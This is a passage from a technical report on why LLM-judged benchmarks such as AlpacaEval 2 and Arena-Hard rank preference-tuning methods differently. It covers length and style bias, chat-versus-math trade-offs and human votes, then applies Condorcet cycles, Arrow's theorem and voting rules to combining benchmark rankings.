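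| Llama-3-70B, detailed and logical | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, detailed and logical | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

Raw win rates differ from the ordinary human votes by 3.9 points on average, and length-controlled win rates differ by 13.6. The largest error is for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers, which win 10.8% of human votes but have a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable.

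That comparison is somewhat unfair to the correction because it estimates the result for answers of equal length, while people voted on answers of unequal length. The matched human votes are a better target. For the six sets of detailed answers, length-controlled win rates are closer to those votes than raw win rates are, with an average error of 4.6 points rather than 7.2. For the three concise sets, length-controlled win rates are still much worse, with an average error of 15.5 points, compared with 7.4 for raw win rates.

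The length correction seems to give concise answers too much credit, probably because it has to extrapolate. If nearly all of a model's answers are shorter than the baseline's, the data contain few comparisons at equal length. CPO may have the opposite problem, since its average answer is more than 50% longer than the baseline's. Its true length-controlled win rate could be higher or lower than the regression estimate.

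AdapAlpaca avoids this extrapolation, and its judge's results stay within about 1.2 points of the human results in every row. But its length ranges are wide. GPT-4 Turbo's references in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 50-word answer is still compared with a much longer one. Matching lengths also changes the reference answers, and a model told to write 900 words may write a worse answer than it normally would.

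### Bias or a better answer

Hu and colleagues argue that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more information. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of its "desirability", such as correctness and consistency, and its "information mass", which they measure by entropy. To separate length from information, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row. The judge preferred the original, and it also penalized answers filled with unrelated details.

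Their data suggest that the judge doesn't exaggerate people's preference for detail either. GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers had a win rate 50.8 points higher than its concise answers when people compared them, and 49.9 points higher when the judge did. The difference was also larger with people than with the judge for Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B. The preference for detail has a limit. Answers averaging 708 words won 71.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, but answers averaging 913 words won 67.0%.

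AlpacaEval's developers initially did not correct for length because human annotators also preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues added a correction after seeing how far models on the leaderboard could exploit this preference. Users can get a longer answer by asking for one, so a training method that only makes answers longer adds little.

Informative answers can also be wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than chance when it was misleading in 50%.

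The better measure therefore depends on how people will use the model. If they will read its answers at their default length, the raw win rate includes a preference about length that many of them share. If they will specify the length themselves, a comparison at equal length is more useful. CPO could reasonably rank higher for the first group than for the second.

### Length bias in current judges

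Most of these results come from GPT-4 Turbo, and newer judges differ in how they respond to length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges, including GPT-5-mini, compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear verdict. When the team made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one still won 57%, though winners were only about one word longer on average. A one-word difference can hardly have that much effect, so some other quality of the longer summaries probably contributed to both figures.

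*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested useful length and filler separately. When the shorter answer was truncated, each of the five judges chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases. When the longer answer contained added filler, the Gemini and Llama judges favored it, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 penalized the filler. Overall, Claude was the only judge that preferred shorter answers.

Older tests could miss a judge's bias against length because they padded only the worse answer, which makes a judge with that bias look more accurate. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, also padded the better answer on 500 math and science questions. Padding the better answer exposes the bias by making such a judge less accurate.

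Norman and colleagues measured a bias close to zero for all 21 judges they tested on MT-Bench, but they warn that this may not hold for other tasks or instructions. Because results differ this much, replacing GPT-4 Turbo could easily change the rank of a method with unusually long answers. Whether the method rose or fell would depend on the new judge and on whether the extra words are useful.

### Formatting and Arena-Hard's style adjustment

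Training methods can also lead models to format their answers differently. In one example from Meng and colleagues, a DPO model answers a question with a single numbered list of six points, while the SimPO model groups its advice under three headings. A judge biased toward headings could score the SimPO answer higher even if the advice were equally good.

Arena-Hard's style adjustment extends the length correction to formatting. Li and colleagues add the difference in length and the density of headings, lists and bold text to the Bradley-Terry model that turns verdicts into scores. They divide the length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so answers of 812 and 539 tokens differ by $273/1351$, or 0.20. The adjusted score estimates how the models would compare if they wrote in the same style. Length had the strongest effect, and formatting had a smaller one.

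Human voters show similar preferences. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also collects votes between pairs of models, estimated a length coefficient of 0.17 in its first stage and 0.39 in its second. A positive coefficient means longer answers win more often after accounting for the models and their formatting. Only the second estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Arena.ai, the successor to Chatbot Arena, has shown style-adjusted ratings by default since May 2025, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) applies a similar adjustment to votes from a French arena.

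Arena-Hard v2.0 uses the style adjustment in its official configuration, and its judge prompt separately calls for answers that are "not verbose or excessive". But the adjustment can make it harder to compare judges. When Yorke estimated the style coefficients separately for each judge, the 4-point difference between the scores from GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank to about 2 points. Part of the original difference may come from how the judges respond to style, but Yorke cautions that the new coefficients absorb each judge's preferences and can't isolate that effect. Using the same coefficients for both judges would leave the 4-point difference unchanged, because both judges score the same answers.

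Ranking the nine methods in the SimPO paper by style-adjusted Arena-Hard scores would help test whether length explains why CPO ranks first on Mistral-7B-Instruct. If it does, CPO should fall and the ranking should move closer to the one from length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Anyone who still has the original answers and verdicts could calculate the new ranking without running the retired judge again.

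## Evidence from checkable tasks and human votes

Two benchmarks can also disagree because one method is better at one kind of task and worse at another. A real difference should recur when researchers retrain both methods with new seeds, which rules out a lucky checkpoint. It should also recur with a different judge, which rules out one judge's taste, and with new prompts of the same kind, which rules out a lucky sample. Each method's lead has to recur on the task where it was ahead, because the benchmarks would also disagree if one lead were real and the other were luck.

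Results on tests with an answer key don't depend on a judge's preferences. These tests can still mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, and their scores still have sampling noise, which is enough to explain why Li's models ranked differently on GSM8K and MATH.

### Chat scores and math scores

Meng and colleagues ran their 36 tuned models, nine methods on each of four starting models, on six tests with fixed answers. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, moved by at most about 3 points. TruthfulQA scores mostly rose, with SimPO gaining between 1.6 and 14.1 points. On GSM8K, a math test, 29 of the 36 models scored below their starting model, although all 36 beat it on AlpacaEval 2.

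| Starting model | GSM8K before tuning | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | Swaps between AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K, 36 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 24, plus one tie |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 | 30 |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K rank 102 of the 144 pairs in opposite order (71%), and Arena-Hard and GSM8K do so for 101. The two judged benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, disagree on only 38. Some of the GSM8K gaps are small, especially on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where all nine methods score within about 5 points of each other. Others are far too large to be sampling noise. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SLiC-HF is last on AlpacaEval 2 but beats DPO by 16.8 points on GSM8K, about 9 standard errors of the difference.

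Four of the nine methods, RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, have an SFT term in their loss. With both Llama models, these four rank in the last four places on AlpacaEval 2 and the first four on GSM8K. A random GSM8K order would put them in the first four places with a probability of 1 in 126. The pattern is weaker with Mistral-7B, where RRHF scores only 4.8% on GSM8K.

Without an SFT term, training can make both the preferred and the rejected response less probable, and Meng and colleagues suspect that this hurts math in particular, where changing one token can make a right answer wrong. They added the term to SimPO, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ArmoRM labels. The GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. This is good evidence that the loss function itself can improve one skill while weakening another, although it comes from one run of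 each version.

The learning rate can produce the same trade-off within a single method. Halving it for SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 44.6% but raised the score on a zero-shot version of GSM8K from 57.4% to 77.0%. The model scored 78.5% on GSM8K before tuning. Anyone who chooses between these learning rates by AlpacaEval 2 alone will pick the higher one, and may then blame SimPO for the large drop in math performance.

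With Gemma-2-9B, neither method lowered the math score. SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4% and GSM8K from 87.4% to 88.0%, while DPO raised GSM8K to 88.5%. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained two other models with DPO on five preference datasets, and GSM8K rose in all ten cases, by 0.2 to 6.1 points. One of the datasets was UltraFeedback, on which DPO had lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 7.7 points in the SimPO paper. So DPO and SimPO don't always reduce math ability.

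The training prompts also matter. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an online version of DPO. Training on chat prompts alone lowered accuracy on 500 competition math problems from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and math prompts together raised it to 57.3%. The combined training also gave a slightly higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than chat alone (65.6% versus 62.8%).

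### Style and substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that score highly with judges also do well on knowledge, safety and instruction following. For eight leading models, they compared scores on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, with scores on two collections of fixed tests, LiveBench and HELM. The two fixed collections correlated at 0.94 with each other, and Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard's correlations with the fixed collections were only 0.51 and 0.40. With so few models, however, a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

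They then rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave separate verdicts on five criteria before its overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, these were the correlations with the overall score:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges prioritize style. The correlations alone can't establish that, because a judge that likes an answer overall may rate its style highly for that reason. The instructions also defined good style as varied and conversational, without needless lists, so a high style rating doesn't necessarily mean the judge prefers headings and bullet points.

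Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. They made all of their best model's responses worse in one way at a time. Adding one important factual error to each response cut the model's score by 13%, shortening the responses as far as possible cut it by 63%, and making the tone sarcastic cut it by 96%. These drops aren't strictly comparable, since one wrong fact in a long answer is a smaller change than sarcasm throughout. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and current judges are much better at spotting wrong answers. Still, a judge that takes off only 13% for an important error in every response can easily rank a less accurate method first.

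Feuer and colleagues also compared models before and after DPO for three SFT datasets. DPO raised Arena-Hard scores by 4.6 to 22.8 points and safety by 0.4 to 5.0, but lowered knowledge by 1.0 to 1.8. Instruction following changed by no more than 2 points in either direction. The number of SFT examples was the best predictor of all three fixed-answer scores, but not of Arena-Hard. The ranking of SFT datasets also depended on the benchmark. The model trained on Tulu beat the one trained on Magpie in knowledge, instruction following and safety, but scored 4.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 18.0% for the Magpie model.

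For one SFT model they compared five preference-tuning methods:

| Method | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| R-DPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Arena-Hard ranks nine of the ten pairs of methods in the opposite order from the knowledge scores, and the same nine in the opposite order from the instruction-following scores. Most of the knowledge and instruction-following gaps in those pairs are within the margins of error (about 0.5 and 3.5 points, respectively). But ORPO clearly leads IPO in knowledge, by 2.3 points, and clearly ranks last in safety. Fixed-answer tests therefore don't give a single ranking by "substance" either.

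ORPO's result fits the pattern in the SimPO paper, where methods with an SFT term retained more of their math performance. But ORPO's result may not be independent evidence, because Feuer and colleagues used public checkpoints where they could, including some from the SimPO team.

### What moves with data, method and reward model

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from one SFT model, TÜLU 2 13B, and changed one part of the training at a time. They used eleven tests, most of them with fixed answers. Changing the preference data had the largest effect. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Truthfulness scores ranged from 54.7 to 69.3, while factual knowledge scores stayed within a point.

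Replacing DPO with PPO on the same data raised the average by only 0.7 points, but it moved the separate skills in different directions:

| Preference data | Coding, PPO minus DPO | Truthfulness, PPO minus DPO | Safety, PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
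| UltraFeedback | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

Ivison and colleagues list safety among the skills that PPO improves most, but the whole average gain in safety comes from one of the five datasets. The evidence for coding is stronger, because PPO beats DPO with all five. If the methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five about once in 16 tries. DPO leads on truthfulness with four of the five, so PPO seems to be better for coding and DPO for truthfulness. This pattern is less clear with a second starting model, Llama 3 8B. PPO's coding lead shrank to 0.3 points with that model, and PPO fell 0.6 points behind when a larger reward model was used. The larger reward model also put PPO ahead on truthfulness.

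Two benchmarks can rank models in opposite orders even when the training method is the same and only the reward model differs. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with two 70-billion-parameter reward models that had nearly equal RewardBench scores. The one trained on UltraFeedback alone gave 58.0% on GSM8K and 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2, while the one trained on a mixture gave 51.5% and 31.6%. Longer PPO training also raised AlpacaEval scores while scores fell on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter post by one of the paper's authors, calls the PPO models "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" despite their high AlpacaEval scores. The post also estimates that variants of an algorithm usually differ less than popular datasets do.

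Some data effects pass part of the recurrence test. With both starting models, Djuhera and colleagues got the best IFEval score from the TuluDPO dataset and the best HumanEval score from a dataset of code pairs. TuluDPO beat the code data on IFEval by 7 to 10 points.

The most consistent difference is between offline and online training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that offline DPO scored lower than online DPO on three math tests, and also on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o as the judge. Online DPO and GRPO were much closer. On Arena-Hard, online DPO led when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but GRPO led by 54.3% to 50.4% when GPT-4o was. Online DPO won on AlpacaEval 2 with either judge, so whether the two benchmarks disagree about these methods depends on which model judges Arena-Hard. The 50 seeds in the math results vary only the sampling of answers, so they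 don't measure how much the results would change with retraining.

### Human votes on tuned models

Meng and colleagues submitted their Gemma-2-9B model tuned with SimPO to Chatbot Arena. In September 2024 it ranked 25th, the highest of any model under 10 billion parameters, while the untuned model ranked 36th. The votes confirm that tuning made the model more popular, but they can't show whether SimPO beats DPO because the team did not submit the DPO version. Votes on both versions would have been useful because SimPO led DPO by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 0.2 on Arena-Hard.

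Direct human comparisons of methods are mostly small and come from papers proposing one of the methods. For *KTO* (2024), annotators compared responses from Mistral 7B models with reference answers. KTO won 72.9% of 214 comparisons and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the order was the same but the gap was smaller, 65.2% to 60.0%. In the SimPO paper, however, DPO beats KTO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with all four starting models. The two papers used different training data and prompts, so this conflict doesn't show that human and model judges disagree.

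*MaPPO* (2025), which adds prior knowledge to DPO's loss, has a larger human study, with five raters for each of 1,000 prompts. The majority preferred the new version on 59.4% of prompts, while GPT-4.1 preferred it 52.9% of the time. Most of this difference could come from counting majorities instead of individual votes. If each rater independently preferred the new version 55% of the time, a majority of five would prefer it on 59% of prompts.

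People have also preferred PPO to DPO in more than one study. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), PPO won 45% of comparisons on dialogues and DPO 29%, with the rest tied. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), which proposes a DPO variant that gives uncertain pairs less weight, PPO led DPO by 3.2 points on both dialogue and summarization. PPO beat the new variant on one of these tasks and lost to it on the other, but the margins were 0.7 and 0.4 points on 200 items each, well within the noise. In *LiPO* (2024), raters preferred the paper's method to two forms of DPO on both of its tasks.

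Human votes are imperfect evidence of answer quality. Voters respond to length and formatting too, and they often disagree with model judges about single answers. In the KTO and PPO studies, GPT-4 matched individual human verdicts 60% to 69% of the time. The KTO study also excluded questions that needed special expertise, such as coding, so its votes can't resolve a disagreement about Arena-Hard's technical prompts. Training on human votes can also reduce safety. When Ivison and colleagues trained TÜLU 2 with DPO on two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with one set and 58.1 with the other. They infer that the voters tended to prefer more toxic answers, although a dislike of refusals could have had a similar effect.

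### Few swaps have faced the test

The three papers that compare AlpacaEval 2 with Arena-Hard contain 72 swaps between methods. None reports repeated training runs or repeats both benchmarks with a second judge. The closest thing to a retest is in *LSC-DPO*, which rescored the SimPO team's Llama-3-8B models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1. Four of the five original swaps for that starting model involve only methods included in the retest.

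Three of the four swaps disappear with the new judge: DPO, R-DPO and IPO now rank in the same order on Arena-Hard as on AlpacaEval 2. The fourth, between SLiC-HF and ORPO, remains, but it depends on a 0.1-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 that is reversed in the SimPO paper's own appendix. The retest can't prove that the three swaps were accidents, because it has unexplained results for the SFT model. Still, no swap for that starting model has clearly recurred.

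The trade-off between chat and math has better support. It appears with several starting models and on both judged benchmarks, and adding an SFT term to SimPO reproduces it. The evidence still lacks repeated training runs, which would be expensive. If scores vary between seeds by 3.6 points, as Melikidze and colleagues found for SimPO and IPO on AlpacaEval 2, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about nine training runs of each method.

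## What social choice theory says about combining rankings

When benchmarks disagree, a team that wants a single ranking of methods has to combine the benchmarks' rankings. Social choice theory studies how to do this in elections, where each voter ranks the candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theory to machine learning by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. In this report, the voters are benchmarks and the candidates are tuning methods.

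### A cycle in published results

The most obvious way to combine rankings is to take a majority vote on each pair of methods, placing A above B if more benchmarks rank A above B than B above A. This can fail with only three methods and three benchmarks. The scores below are from Meng and colleagues for the Mistral-7B base model, with GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge. Ranks among the three methods are in parentheses.

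| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.7 (1) | 7.0 (3) | 7.3 (2) |
| IPO | 11.8 (2) | 7.5 (1) | 7.2 (3) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 (3) | 7.3 (2) | 7.4 (1) |

ORPO beats IPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. IPO beats SLiC-HF on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. SLiC-HF beats ORPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. This is a Condorcet cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever method the team picks, another method beats it on two of the three benchmarks.

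Noise could easily have produced this cycle. The three Arena-Hard scores lie within half a point of each other, which is less than half a standard error, and the MT-Bench scores lie within 0.2. With GPT-4 Turbo as the MT-Bench judge, SLiC-HF and ORPO tie and the cycle disappears. Three unrelated rankings of three methods form a cycle 1 time in 18.

The paper reports results for nine tuned methods on this model, which form 84 groups of three. Unrelated rankings would produce four or five cycles among those groups, but this is the only one. Majority voting puts SimPO, R-DPO and DPO above the three methods in the cycle, and KTO, CPO and RRHF below them. Benchmarks can also order many pairs of methods differently without producing many cycles. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, where AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard disagree most, the same three benchmarks produce no cycle, although two pairs of methods tie.

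### Arrow's theorem

Other rules avoid cycles, but they have other faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that every rule for combining rankings must have at least one fault from a short list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which here become:

| Condition | What it requires of the combining rule |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It works for every possible set of benchmark rankings, including rankings with ties. |
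| Social ordering | It always returns a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every benchmark puts A above B, the combined ranking does too. |
| Non-dictatorship | No benchmark gets its way on every pair it doesn't tie, whatever the other benchmarks show. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The combined order of A and B depends only on how each benchmark orders A and B. |

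By Arrow's theorem, no rule can meet all five conditions when there are three or more methods, but a rule can meet any four. Majority voting fails only social ordering. Using AlpacaEval 2 alone fails only non-dictatorship, and listing the methods alphabetically fails only weak Pareto.

A benchmark is a "dictator" in the technical sense only if the combined ranking has to follow it for every possible set of results. AlpacaEval 2 isn't a dictator just because the combined ranking happens to match it in one table.

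Independence is the most disputed condition. It rules out using KTO's results to decide between ORPO and IPO, even though KTO was in the same experiment. That seems sensible for comparing ORPO with IPO, but the positions of other methods can also be informative. If ORPO ranks one place above IPO on one benchmark and six places below it on another, a rule that meets the condition can't take the sizes of those gaps into account.

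### Why the conditions conflict

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. The simplest of the proofs has four steps:

1. Suppose every benchmark ranks method B either first or last. The combined ranking must then also put B first or last. If it didn't, some method A would rank at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some method C. Now move C above A on every benchmark. B is at one end of each ranking, so this changes no comparison that involves B. By independence, A still ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. But every benchmark now puts C above A, so the combined ranking must do so too, which is a contradiction.
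2. Start with B last on every benchmark and move it to first place on one benchmark at a time. B starts last in the combined ranking and ends first. By step 1 it can never be in between, so a change on one particular benchmark must move it all the way from last to first. Call that benchmark the pivot.
3. The pivot dictates the order of any two other methods, A and C. Let it rank A above B and B above C. On the other benchmarks, leave B where it was when the pivot changed, and order A and C in any way. Every comparison of A with B is then the same as just before the change, when B was last overall, so A goes above B. Every comparison of B with C is the same as just after the change, when B was first, so B goes above C. A therefore goes above C, whatever the other benchmarks show.
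4. Repeat the argument with C in place of B. This gives a benchmark that dictates the order of A and B. It must be the same pivot, because in step 2 the pivot's change alone moved B past A.

Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem are closely connected. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) proves that a simple procedure finds, for every rule without a dictator, a set of rankings that leads to a contradiction, as the cycle does for majority voting. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) extends this result to rankings with ties.

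The theorem covers how a rule behaves across all possible results, so it matters most to someone who must choose the rule in advance, such as a leaderboard maintainer. It is less clear that the theorem applies to a single finished table. The philosopher Susan Hurley raised this objection about moral criteria, since a criterion, unlike a person, can rank the same options in only one way. The same is nearly true of a benchmark with a fixed judge and fixed checkpoints. But new methods and retrained models keep producing new sets of rankings, which a leaderboard's rule has to handle.

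### Three voting rules

Borda's rule gives a method one point for every method below it on each benchmark, and half a point for every tie. Copeland's rule takes the pairwise majority votes and subtracts each method's losses from its wins. Kemeny's rule looks for the ranking with the fewest swaps against the benchmarks in total. For the nine methods on the Mistral-7B base model, the rules give:

| Rule | Ranking, with points where the rule gives them |
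|---|---|
| Borda | SimPO 21, R-DPO 20.5, DPO 18, ORPO 13, SLiC-HF 12.5, IPO 11, KTO 6, CPO and RRHF 3 |
| Copeland | SimPO 8, R-DPO 6, DPO 4, ORPO, IPO and SLiC-HF 0, KTO −4, CPO −6, RRHF −8 |
| Kemeny | SimPO, R-DPO, DPO, then the three methods in the cycle, then KTO, CPO, RRHF |

Under Kemeny's rule, three orders of the methods in the cycle tie. ORPO > IPO > SLiC-HF, IPO > SLiC-HF > ORPO and SLiC-HF > ORPO > IPO each differ from the three benchmarks' rankings by a total of four swaps, while the other three possible orders each differ by five.

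All three rules put SimPO first, but under Borda it leads R-DPO by only half a point. SimPO is 4.1 points ahead of R-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.6 ahead on Arena-Hard, while R-DPO leads by 0.1 on MT-Bench. Borda scores depend on the order of the methods on each benchmark, not the size of the gaps between them, so R-DPO's small lead can nearly offset SimPO's two large ones.

Borda's rule also breaks independence. When only ORPO, IPO and SLiC-HF are compared, each gets three points. Adding KTO, which scored 13.1, 5.6 and 7.0, gives ORPO six points and the other two five each. If a better KTO run had matched DPO's scores of 15.1, 10.4 and 7.3, SLiC-HF would have overtaken ORPO, with 4 points to 3.5, even though the order of those two would be the same on every benchmark.

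The choice of baselines therefore matters. Authors who rank methods by average place, which is equivalent to Borda's rule, could improve their own method's position by adding or dropping another method, whether deliberately or by accident.

Borda's rule can even fail to pick a method that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two voters rank four candidates B, A, C, D and one ranks them A, C, D, B. B beats each of the others by two votes to one, but A wins under Borda by seven points to six. The Copeland and Kemeny rules always put such a candidate first, but they still violate independence and often leave ties.

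Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often adding a system to a ranking changes the order of two others. They used two collections of language tests, GLUE with 30 systems and SuperGLUE with 22. In each of 50 repetitions, they started with two random systems and added the rest one at a time. With Borda's rule, the order of the original two changed an average of 8.0 times per repetition on GLUE and 5.4 times on SuperGLUE, compared with 2.8 and 0.9 times with Copeland's rule. Averaging the scores directly never changed the order.

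On SuperGLUE, three of the five voting rules compared ranked a different system first than the average score did. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places when a voting rule replaced the average.

Rofin and colleagues left out Kemeny's rule because finding the best ranking is computationally hard with many candidates. A typical paper on preference tuning compares too few methods for this to be a problem. Nine methods, for example, have 362,880 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all quickly.

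### Averaging scores

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. Averaging benchmark scores also uses the size of the gaps between methods, and it meets the independence condition in the sense that ORPO's lead over IPO depends only on those two methods' scores. But whoever averages the scores must decide how much a point on one benchmark is worth on another.

For the three methods in the cycle, a simple average of the reported scores gives ORPO 9.7, IPO 8.8 and SLiC-HF 8.5. AlpacaEval 2 largely determines this order because its scores range over 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 on Arena-Hard and 0.2 on MT-Bench. Multiplying the MT-Bench grades by ten, to put them on a scale up to 100, moves SLiC-HF (30.7) above IPO (30.4), while ORPO stays first (31.6).

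A common remedy is to divide each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation across the methods, so every benchmark has the same spread. SLiC-HF then ranks first of the three. But the standard deviation depends on which methods are in the table. Adding KTO widens the spread on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, so the gaps between the other methods on those benchmarks count for less, and ORPO moves ahead of SLiC-HF. Standardizing therefore violates independence again. Using fixed standard deviations from an earlier set of models would avoid this, though someone would still have to choose the set.

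The economist Amartya Sen showed that no method of combining numerical scores avoids the impossibility unless the scores of different voters are comparable. Exact numbers aren't necessary, because if all voters use the same grades, such as "good", "acceptable" and "poor", ranking candidates by their median grade satisfies versions of all five conditions.

Median grades could work when several judges grade the same responses with the same instructions, provided that "good" means the same to each judge. They are less suitable for combining different benchmarks, because scores such as MT-Bench grades and Arena-Hard win rates have no common scale. If each voter has its own standard for each grade, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and the impossibility result applies again.

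### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt measured how these problems affect seven existing benchmarks that average scores and eleven that rank models by how often they beat other models across tasks. For each benchmark, they measured diversity, the extent to which its tasks rank models differently. Diversity is 0 when all tasks give the same ranking and 1 when the ranks cancel out completely.

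They also measured how much changes that should be irrelevant could alter the final ranking. For rankings based on average scores, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task toward chance, which shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order, so it has the same effect as giving the task less weight. For rankings based on wins, they added weaker models to a comparison of the top 20%. In both cases, an algorithm searched for the changes that would reorder the models most.

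More diverse collections were more sensitive to these changes, with a correlation between diversity and sensitivity of 0.96 for average scores and 0.61 for rankings based on wins. The search reversed 11% of the pairs of models on GLUE, which had a diversity of 0.16, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82. In more than half of the collections that rank by wins, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the list.

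Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because changing the weights or adding models can't alter the result if every task gives the same ranking. The 54% is also a worst case, since the algorithm could randomize 99% or more of a task's labels. When at least half of the labels had to stay unchanged, it reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A choice of weights could matter this much, but most choices would matter less.

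The same measure of diversity is 0.28 for the Mistral-7B base model and 0.83 for Mistral-7B-Instruct in the SimPO paper's results on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. Three unrelated rankings would average 0.67. A combined ranking is therefore fairly stable for the base model, but for Mistral-7B-Instruct it depends heavily on how much weight each benchmark gets.

### When majority voting works

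Real benchmarks don't produce every possible set of rankings, so the sets that cause problems for a rule may never occur in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines three patterns that prevent cycles. The first two do so only when the number of voters is odd.

| Pattern | What it means | Why it might occur with tuning methods |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | The methods fit on a line on which each benchmark has a favorite point and ranks methods lower the further they are from it. | Benchmarks might differ only in the response length they favor. |
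| Group-separable | Any set of methods splits into two groups, and every benchmark puts the whole of one group above or below the other. | Some methods might be clearly better than the rest on every benchmark. |
| Distance-restricted | No two benchmarks have more than one swap between them. | The benchmarks might be near copies of each other. |

The rankings that form the ORPO, IPO and SLiC-HF cycle can't be single-peaked, because each method is last on one benchmark. If the three methods were on a line, the middle one would never be last, since it is always closer to the peak than one of the ends is. The rankings don't meet the distance restriction for any of the four starting models in the SimPO paper, because AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard differ by at least four swaps on each.

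Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in the 57 subjects of MMLU. They used metrics as the voters instead of benchmarks: four ways of scoring accuracy, plus response time and response length. They searched groups of three models and three metrics and found cycles in 51 subjects. On formal logic, for instance, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three metrics.

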